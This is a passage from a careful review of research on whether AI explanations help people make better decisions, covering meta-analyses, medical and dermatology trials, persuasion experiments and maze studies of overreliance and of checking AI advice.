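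After Haag removed the high-risk studies, the SMD was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The interval includes zero, so these studies can't establish that explanations help at all. The change from 0.09 to 0.07 makes little practical difference, because both amount to less than one percentage point in the example above. Even at the upper end of the interval, 0.15, the average benefit in these experiments would be small.

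When Haag compared explained advice with no support, the studies at low risk of bias had a larger SMD (0.62) than the other studies (0.37), although this difference could easily be chance. So the benefit of explained advice over no advice looks sound, but the extra benefit of adding an explanation to the advice depends partly on the weakest evidence.

Many experiments also compared several kinds of explanation with the same control group. Haag divided that group's size among the comparisons to avoid counting the same people repeatedly, but this only partly allows for the overlap. The interval may therefore be somewhat too narrow, and its lower limit of 0.01 too high.

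Haag also compared explanation types. The SMD over AI-only support was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the figure for feature attributions was significantly above zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't establish that feature attributions work better than counterfactuals. The types could still differ, because the interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, wide enough for a modest harm or a modest benefit. The counterfactual category also included "anchors", which are rules stating what is enough to keep the prediction the same.

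### What the estimate leaves out

Haag excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task. Those explanations come too late to help with the decision just made, but they may teach people something useful for the next one. The SMD of 0.09 therefore measures how much explanations help with the decision at hand, and is very little evidence of whether people learn from them.

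Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, those in which participants had to predict the model's output, and those in which they estimated a value on a continuous scale, such as a house price. Haag analyzed only accuracy, so the results don't show whether an explanation saved time or helped an officer justify a rejection.

More seriously, Haag could not test whether the effect of explanations depended on the AI's own accuracy, because most of the studies did not report the necessary measures or varied too little. As the accounting formula showed, the same reactions to explanations can raise overall accuracy with a good model and lower it with a worse one.

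Haag compared three types of explanation, none of them narrative. So the pooled figure is mainly evidence about explanations that highlight words, give numerical contributions or show similar cases, and it may not apply to the written rationales that language models now produce.

### Two other reviews

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues had only nine articles to analyze. They compared AI advice with and without explanations in 11 experimental conditions and found an SMD of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's estimate was close to this, but it drew on some of the same articles, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. Haag's larger sample mainly narrowed the range of plausible averages.

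The two analyses also defined explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score, such as "90% sure", as an explanation, while Haag allowed such scores in the comparison group, which received AI advice without explanations. If confidence scores help people, Haag's choice makes explanations look less useful by improving the comparison group's decisions.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines more broadly how people working with AI compare with unaided people, and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of the results concern decisions between fixed options, but some come from other kinds of task.

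| Review | Comparison | Pooled SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against no support | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Haag | Explained advice against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against AI-only support | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
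| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People did considerably better with AI than without it, so the last row does not mean that AI advice harmed their decisions. But on average, an organisation would have got more accurate results by using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better.

Combining people with an AI gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task (−0.54), but better results than either alone when people were better (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro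 and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, though they can't confirm this from their data.

Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this by comparing experiments in which the AI explained itself with experiments in which it didn't. This is a weaker test than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations may have differed in many other ways, such as having harder tasks, that could hide a real benefit. Haag's comparisons avoid this problem because both groups came from the same experiment. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that they agree.

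### Separating the answer from the explanation

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern within a single task. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing and eight options to choose from. The students earned money for each right answer.

Each student answered every puzzle in three stages. They first chose an answer unaided, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the model's output or a short rationale from a language model. At every stage, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

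| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose by nearly 13 points when participants saw the AI's answer, while their confidence stayed about the same. Seeing the explanation made them more confident but about as accurate as before. Statistical tests supported both increases and showed no evidence that accuracy changed after the explanation.

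Accuracy seems to have stayed flat because the explanation had little effect whether the AI was right or wrong, not because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With only 27 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The explanation may also have had less effect because the students saw it only after committing to an answer twice. Some students may have become more confident just because they went over the problem again. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group looked at the puzzles a third time without an explanation.

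Cohen and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoided these problems of order. They assigned 100 students to groups of 20 and showed each group only one display. Accuracy again did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw an explanation. The groups were small, so this too is weak evidence against a small effect.

### What a small average can hide

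A small average effect might mean that explanations make little difference anywhere, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others.

Schemmer and colleagues' results allow for the second possibility. Their interval of −0.15 to 0.30 describes the uncertainty about the average effect. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of another, similar experiment is likely to fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that range would run from about six points worse to about seven points better. The individual results ranged even more widely, from −0.55 to 1.36, but the highest came from an experiment in which only 15 people saw that kind of explanation.

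Two results from the same paper, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), show how this can happen. Participants predicted whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend, and the explanations in both tasks were anchor rules. According to Schemmer and colleagues' figures, explanations raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 73.0% on income and lowered it from 63.9% to 60.0% on reoffending. These changes average to a drop of less than half a point, much smaller than the change in either task. The gain on income could be due to chance. The loss on reoffending is harder to dismiss, but it comes from groups of 50 people, and the paper concluded only that explanations gave no specific benefit.

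Cohen and colleagues found a much larger difference when they switched from visual puzzles to logic questions from law-school admission tests. In a third experiment, 80 students answered ten questions with advice that was right on six of them. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, compared with 72.5% for those who also read a language model's explanation. This 24-point gain is more than twenty times the 0.9 points that the pooled SMD suggests. Students who read explanations written by human experts got 55.5% right, which was not clearly different from the score with the AI's answer alone.

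One possible reason is that written arguments suit verbal problems, whereas people reading an explanation of a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. Haag offers a similar explanation for the mixed results in the wider literature, based on *cognitive fit theory*, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that matches the mental work of the task. This would explain why the type of explanation alone predicted so little. But the experiments do not isolate the cause, because the logic questions also came with a different AI model and different explanations. Each group also had only 20 people again.

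The conditions of an experiment may matter as much as the task. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review according to whether participants learned the right answer after each decision (outcome feedback). When people working with AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of human or AI alone (−0.31). When they had both, they tended to do better (0.30), although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, included zero.

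Studies without feedback supplied 148 of the results with explanations, and those with feedback supplied 24, so any average over them mostly describes people who never learned whether the AI had been right. Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis is a reason to hesitate before doing so, because the usual experiment, which gives no feedback, may be a poor setting for finding a benefit. The reanalysis doesn't prove that feedback makes explanations work, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

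Haag's larger sample gives some reason to doubt that strong opposite effects are common. About 50% of the variation among its results was beyond what chance would produce, but that share fell to 15% when Haag removed the five results furthest from the average. The SMD barely changed, ending at 0.10. Haag infers that a few experimental conditions account for most of the variation. However, removing the most extreme results was bound to make the rest look more alike, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems.

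Explanations could change many decisions even if every experiment found the same small gain in accuracy, because people might accept more right advice and more wrong advice, with the effects largely offsetting each other. Pooling more measurements of overall accuracy would not reveal this.

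## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong advice?

An explanation gives people reasons to accept an AI's recommendation, and it usually does so even when the recommendation is wrong. Several recent experiments that examined right and wrong advice separately suggest that explanations, especially written ones, often make wrong advice harder to reject. It is less clear why this happens.

### The persuasion account

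One common answer is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. A loan officer who reads a fluent argument for rejecting an applicant concludes that the system understands lending, so she gives its recommendation more weight, even if she hasn't checked the argument or followed it closely. This would explain why random heatmaps made people accept an AI's verdicts on hotel reviews more often.

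Judging human advisers by their explanations makes sense. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues cite research by Graeber, Roth and Schesch on people who gave each other financial advice. Explanations helped right answers spread more than wrong ones, largely because people explained right answers more richly and listeners found richer explanations persuasive. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so people who judge its advice by the explanation may accept wrong answers.

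If this account is correct, an explanation should increase people's acceptance of wrong advice about as much as their acceptance of right advice, and a more persuasive explanation should have a larger effect. There is fairly good evidence for the first prediction, at least among people with little expertise, but poor evidence for the second.

### Medical students and mistaken diagnoses

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. The study gave 257 medical students in China 15 written cases each. For each case, students divided 100% probability among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the probability again. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw a short clinical rationale for the recommendation. More accurate probabilities earned students more money and increased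 a donation to patients.

Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage a student assigned to the right diagnosis. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when GPT-4o was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when GPT-4o was wrong. Because GPT-4o was right in 73% of the cases, students with explanations did 3.3 points better overall.

The loss of 4.9 points is an average that includes many students whose first diagnosis was wrong. The results look different when students are split by whether their first diagnosis was right. The table shows the average percentage students placed on the right diagnosis at each stage. The figures from before the advice come from the draft by Khanna and colleagues.

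| First diagnosis | AI's advice | Before the advice | After advice alone | After advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When either the student or the AI was right, but not both, explanations moved students about 14 points further towards the AI. The shift was the same whether the AI was correcting a mistake or introducing one, as the persuasion account predicts.

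The table also shows that most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself. Students who started with the right diagnosis lost about 44 points when they saw wrong advice without an explanation, and another 14 when the advice came with one.

Some of that movement was reasonable. Suppose a student puts 80% on one diagnosis and 5% on each of four others, and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends one of those four. If the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, her confidence in her original diagnosis should drop to about 54%. Khanna and colleagues ran this kind of calculation in reverse, using how far each student moved to infer how accurate she thought the AI was.

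| Advice | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that students who saw explanations treated the AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was (88.2% rather than 73%). But students who saw no explanation overrated it by 10.9 points on the same cases, so explanations account for about 4 of the 15.2 points. The instructions also described the AI only as more than 70% accurate, so a student could reasonably have guessed 80%.

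Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a model in which an explanation multiplies the weight a student gives to the recommended diagnosis by an amount that depends on how good the explanation seems. They assume that explanations of right and wrong advice seem equally good on average, which is plausible for a language model. Their main measures track students' beliefs about the diagnosis, not how convincing students found each explanation, so the data are consistent with this mechanism but don't confirm it.

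They also argue that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased revisions more after wrong advice than after right advice. This is hard to interpret because students revised more after wrong advice even without explanations. Students who already had the right diagnosis had little to revise when the advice confirmed it, whereas wrong advice probably contradicted what students thought more often.

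Khanna and colleagues grouped students by skill and confidence, and report that explanations of wrong advice lowered scores most among skilled but unsure students, by 12.4 points. Some of the difference between groups would appear even if all students were equally easy to persuade, because skilled students have more right answers to lose. In their regression, the extra harm to skilled students was not statistically significant.

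Khanna and colleagues tested whether showing an AI's uncertainty makes people more careful with its advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw a set of probabilities, such as 70% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. When the advice was wrong, adding explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation (from 10.4% to 7.3%) and by 6.6 points for those who saw probabilities (from 18.2% to 11.6%). The researchers suggest that a good explanation makes uncertain advice feel certain, but the difference between the two drops is well within the margin of error and could easily be chance. Students who saw probabilities were more accurate both with and without explanations, so showing the uncertainty still seems to have helped, though explanations may have taken away some of the benefit.

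### When the gains and losses cancel

If *p* is again the share of right advice, the students' gains and losses cancel when

6.3*p* = 4.9(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. With an AI that is right more often than that, explanations raise average accuracy. The abstract of the earlier draft gives different effects, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put the break-even point at about 52%. The draft's own table of results has 6.3 and 4.9, so 44% is the better estimate. GPT-4o was well above both.

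This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, the AI would be right on 730 and wrong on 270. If each percentage point of probability counts as a percentage point of correct decisions, explanations would prevent about 46 mistakes when the AI is right and cause about 13 when it is wrong. Explanations are then worth having unless a mistake they cause does more than about three and a half times as much harm as one they prevent. If it does five times as much harm, the AI would have to be right about 80% of the time to justify explanations, and GPT-4o was right 73% of the time.

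The 13 could be worse, for three reasons. An AI may fail on unusual cases, where a missed diagnosis can be especially serious. When a doctor gives up a right answer, the hospital also loses the check it employed her to provide. And explanations made students more certain whether the advice was right or wrong. A doctor who feels certain is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, so the mistake may last longer.

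Khanna and colleagues estimate the value of explanations by assigning the same $11,000 cost to every diagnostic error, which ignores these differences. Their dollar figures also contain an arithmetic error. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 each, is worth about $180 billion a year, roughly 100 times the $1.82 billion they report.

The break-even point may also be much less favourable in other settings. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, but correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations had no effect, providing explanations would do net harm with any AI that was less than perfect. But a trial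 of this size can easily miss a modest gain, so the result is stronger evidence that misleading explanations harm accuracy than that correct ones don't improve it. The result also fits poorly with an account in which correct explanations help as much as misleading ones harm.

### Laypeople and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and people who know less medicine than medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

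In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They had help from an image model whose predictions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Each participant saw one of four displays. One showed only the model's prediction and confidence. The others added a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the prediction, similar photographs with the predicted label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

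The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change from people's unaided accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so the two effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time. The extra harm from written explanations was statistically significant, but the overall differences between displays were not.

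Xu and colleagues think that written explanations are persuasive because they are easy to read. People have to interpret a heatmap or compare a set of photographs, but a paragraph gives them a complete account. Poor writing did not seem to put people off. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the advice was right, people who saw low-rated written explanations still did better than people who saw low-rated heatmaps or similar photographs.

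People can also accept wrong advice for a reason that has little to do with signs of competence. Even in the mistaken explanations, GPT-4V rarely invented features. In one case, the image model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A layperson who checks this against the photograph can see that it is roughly true, but she does not know that harmless moles can look like this too.

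The explanations were more like one-sided evidence than a show of competence, because each one supported the prediction it came with. Even the "similar photographs" all had the label that the AI had chosen, so a person who saw a wrong prediction also saw a row of pictures that seemed to confirm it. If people were only impressed by fluent text, designers might help by making it plainer, but if people are misled by a selection of true facts, designers need to show them the facts on the other side.

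### Why physicians seemed to resist

In the other main experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses, again for 12 cases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with the AI, an increase of 21.5 points.

Physicians showed the opposite pattern from the public, gaining most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from the prediction with a written explanation (about 18). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed under any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects against bad advice. They think laypeople use an explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to check a diagnosis they already have in mind. A physician who disagrees with something in the explanation may then reject a prediction she would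 otherwise have accepted.

Both findings are weaker than they sound. The eight-point difference between the plain prediction and the written explanation could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the study doesn't establish that physicians do better without explanations. And their accuracy may have held steady under wrong advice partly because the task was so hard. They started with about one right answer in nine, so they had very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis still scores zero, so her score doesn't show that she took the advice.

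A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives the expertise account some independent support. Students followed the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and a larger share were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as getting cases right only when the AI did. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the resistance as growing with clinical experience.

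The physicians' caution also lowered their accuracy. Copying the AI's prediction every time would have given the right answer on roughly 80% of the cases, more than twice as often as the physicians managed with its help. The right answer was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so many seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis without putting it first. By the definitions used for the loan officer, their larger problem was underreliance.

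Written explanations did help physicians judge when they were right. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could matter in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can refer the patient to a specialist. Among the public, however, written explanations of wrong predictions weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

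Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's answer. Half the participants made a diagnosis first, then saw the AI's prediction and any explanation. The others saw everything at once, made a diagnosis, then reconsidered it with the AI's output hidden. Final accuracy was the same in both orders, for the public and physicians alike.

The order did seem to affect how many people deferred. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 points among the public, though this was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who were shown written explanations. If the second figure is right, a physician's own first diagnosis helps protect her from wrong advice, and a persuasive text can take its place if she reads it before forming one. But the physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points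 is a difference of three or four physicians.

Each member of the public saw only two wrong AI predictions, and Xu and colleagues counted anyone who got both of those cases wrong as deferential. But people who are bad at the task will often miss both without deferring to the AI. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that deferential people were less accurate from the start (65.8% against 72.5%). In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu draws the lesson that those who could gain most from AI are often the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but the deferential group's lower starting accuracy partly reflects how the study defined deference.

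### Explanations that nobody can check

The layperson with the irregular mole was misled because she could not judge what the irregularity meant. A field experiment is consistent with this, since explanations affected people mainly on questions they could not answer by looking up a fact.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran the experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals for a challenge on global health equity, deciding which were good enough to go on to the next stage. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

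Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than evaluators without it. When GPT-4 recommended failure on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended failure on objective grounds, meaning a matter of fact.

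Suppose GPT-4 fails a proposal for lacking a working prototype. The evaluator can look for the prototype, so a paragraph about its absence adds little. If GPT-4 instead fails the proposal because the idea is not original enough, the evaluator has nothing to look up and only her own impression to weigh against a confident argument. On a simple version of the persuasion account, the explanation would increase agreement in both cases, since the text is equally fluent.

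Unlike Xu's physicians, who were resistant, the experts here were as susceptible as everyone else, but they had a different kind of expertise. Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they were connected with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers. Such people know how the screening works, but that may not make them better at testing a claim about originality.

The experiment can't show that the rationales led anyone into error, because nobody knows which of the 48 proposals deserved to pass. Evaluators who followed GPT-4 more often may have been right to do so. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who engaged more with an objective recommendation to fail a proposal were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. They interpret this as a sign of scrutiny, but evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more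 because they were looking for reasons to overrule the recommendation.

### More persuasive text does not get more agreement

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each person made 20 decisions, either about whether someone's income was above a threshold or about whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o made the predictions and was right in about 70% of cases. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

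Before collecting any data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and lower their accuracy. Instead, only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. The increase was close to significant for moderately persuasive explanations and weaker for extremely persuasive ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

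Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every group, but explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. If an AI is right 70% of the time, following both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only two points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Marusich and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions after seeing the main results, so this comparison deserves less weight than the tests they had planned.

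The strongest text may have had less effect than the neutral text because it read like advertising. The study's analysis of the explanations found exaggerated and manipulative language in it. People also took much longer to decide after reading it, which suggests that it made them hesitate. This result is consistent with the idea that people respond to signs of competence, since competent advisers don't oversell. But it is not consistent with the idea that more persuasion always produces more agreement. The mere presence of a sensible-looking reason seems to be what matters.

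GPT-4o was no longer a recent model by the time Marusich and colleagues finished the study. They used the same instructions to generate explanations with newer models, compared the texts, and did not expect the results to change much. They haven't tested the newer explanations on people.

### Errors that readers notice and errors they miss

The persuasion account is least accurate when an explanation has visible errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied this with the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before giving an answer. They had GPT-4V reason about whether the behaviour in 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture, was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and planted one of three errors in the rest: a missing step, a contradiction, or a detail that was not in the picture or the text. They also varied the tone,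 using words such as "perhaps" to sound hedged and "definitely" to sound confident.

Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and its verdict. They said whether they thought the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
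|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of readers noticed contradictions and invented details in the AI's reasoning, and readers agreed with the AI less and trusted it less when its reasoning contained them. So people do respond to what an explanation contains.

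Six in ten readers, however, did not report missing steps, and agreement was almost as high as with intact reasoning. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues also examined model reasoning with no planted errors and found that omissions were the most common fault, so the errors people catch most easily are not the ones they are most likely to meet. Similarly, the explanation shown to the layperson looking at the irregular mole left out that harmless moles can be irregular.

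The confident tone cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40%, but left agreement and trust almost unchanged. This was unexpected because, on the persuasion account, confidence should increase agreement. Some of the drop may be due to readers reporting fewer errors in reasoning that was sound. Otherwise, confident wording seems to discourage people from looking for faults without making the verdict more appealing.

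Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. They suggest that readers who like the conclusion don't examine the argument. But the question about errors came first, and the same pattern would appear if finding an error changed readers' minds about the conclusion. Asking about errors probably also made people read more critically than they would at work. Because everyone saw some reasoning, the experiment can't show whether people would have agreed less with a verdict without reasoning.

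An explanation that exposes a model's fault may not help if readers don't recognize the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians who saw them did not recover the accuracy they had lost. Persuasive text can't be the reason, because the explanations gave evidence against the model. The clinicians either did not take in what the explanations showed or did not conclude from it that the advice was unreliable.

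## When do explanations help people catch the AI's errors?

The clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations could use them only by noticing what the model relied on, knowing that it was irrelevant, and then making the diagnosis themselves. Accepting the advice took no effort. One account of the disappointing results so far is that this difference in effort determines whether people check the advice. On this view, explanations help people catch errors when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task, and when a right answer matters enough to justify the effort.

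The clearest evidence that explanations help people catch an AI's errors comes from maze puzzles, for which researchers can write an explanation that anyone can check. They can rarely do this for diagnoses or loan decisions, where results are more mixed.

### Is it worth checking?

People who receive advice can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task themselves. Drawing on behavioural economics, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort and likely reward of each option, often without being aware of it, and choose the one that seems most worthwhile.

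Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments used explanations that were about as hard to check as the task was to do. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients with their calories. Judging each ingredient and adding them up is no easier than judging the meal, so people had little reason to check.

This example of the account uses invented figures. Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each maze she gets right, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If she always accepts its answer, she earns an average of 40 cents a maze. If she solves the maze herself, she always gets it right, but it takes effort. Checking the AI's answer also takes effort, and in the 20% of cases where she finds a mistake, she has to solve the maze as well. The table gives her average reward minus the cost of her effort, in cents.

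| Situation | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, answer only | 20 | – | 40 | 30 | – |
| Hard maze, explanation easy to check | 20 | 4 | 40 | 30 | 42 |
| Hard maze, explanation hard to check | 20 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 31 |
| Easy maze, explanation easy to check | 2 | 2 | 40 | 48 | 47.6 |

A person solving a hard maze accepts the AI's answer unless she has an explanation that is easy to check. She may as well solve an easy maze herself, so the explanation makes hardly any difference there. If the reward for a hard maze fell to one cent, she would accept the AI's answer even if the explanation were easy to check.

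On this account, with the figures in the second row, checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 13% of the time. As a model improves, people have less reason to check it, so they will miss a larger share of its remaining errors. They aren't necessarily being lazy, but the person who checks may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. A hospital, for example, may want its doctors to check far more often than the doctors find worthwhile.

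### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the one correct exit out of four in each maze. The researchers simulated an AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. In the main explanation condition, a coloured line also showed the AI's route from the start to its chosen exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall somewhere.

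This explanation is unusually good because people can tell whether the route is wrong by following the line and looking for walls in the way. If there are none, they know that the answer is right. Participants also practised first, with feedback, so they had already seen the AI make mistakes.

In the first study, the mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). With the AI's answer alone, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Showing the route made no clear difference to this overreliance in the easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in the hard ones. If the statistical estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the route as with it. In an additional analysis, people who saw the route were also more accurate overall in the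 hard mazes, so they hadn't merely become suspicious of everything the AI suggested.

The second study made the explanation harder to use by showing the route as a list of directions beside the maze, such as "left, left, up, right", instead of as a line. The information was the same, but people who saw the list accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, in both medium and hard mazes. They did about as badly as people who saw no explanation.

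The written directions didn't increase overreliance, which is evidence against the simplest version of the persuasion account, that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust the AI more. But a list of directions isn't very persuasive, so we can't infer much from this result about the fluent paragraphs that language models write.

In the third study, the researchers made the errors as obvious as they could. One display stopped the line where it hit a wall. This led to less overreliance than showing the answer alone, but was not clearly better than showing the full line. Another display turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

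Only 15 people saw the blue line, and each faced three wrong suggestions, so the 0% comes from 45 decisions. If the true rate of overreliance were 5%, 45 decisions would still include no cases about one time in ten. The blue line also depended on the researchers knowing where the route went wrong, and an AI system that could detect its own illegal move would be more useful if it looked for another exit.

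In the fourth study, participants earned one cent for each right answer in half of the hard mazes and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they stood to earn more, but raising the reward had less effect than making the AI easy to check with the coloured route. On the same reading of the estimates as before, the smaller bonus multiplied the odds of overreliance by about 2.5, while removing the coloured route multiplied them by about 12.

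The bonus matters because the results on difficulty and format don't prove that people were choosing how much effort to make. Someone who tries hard to follow written directions across 2,500 squares may still lose her place and miss the wall. A bonus doesn't make the maze easier to read, so if it reduces overreliance, people must have been able to try harder than they did without it. But money can't be the only reward, because most participants in the earlier studies earned no bonus and still used the coloured route. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and people may check less carefully when the task is dull.

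The last study measured how much people valued an explanation. They chose repeatedly between working with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits and working with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice until it approached the amount at which the person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for the coloured route in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for the coloured route than for the written directions. So people seem to value an explanation for the work it saves them, as the account predicts.

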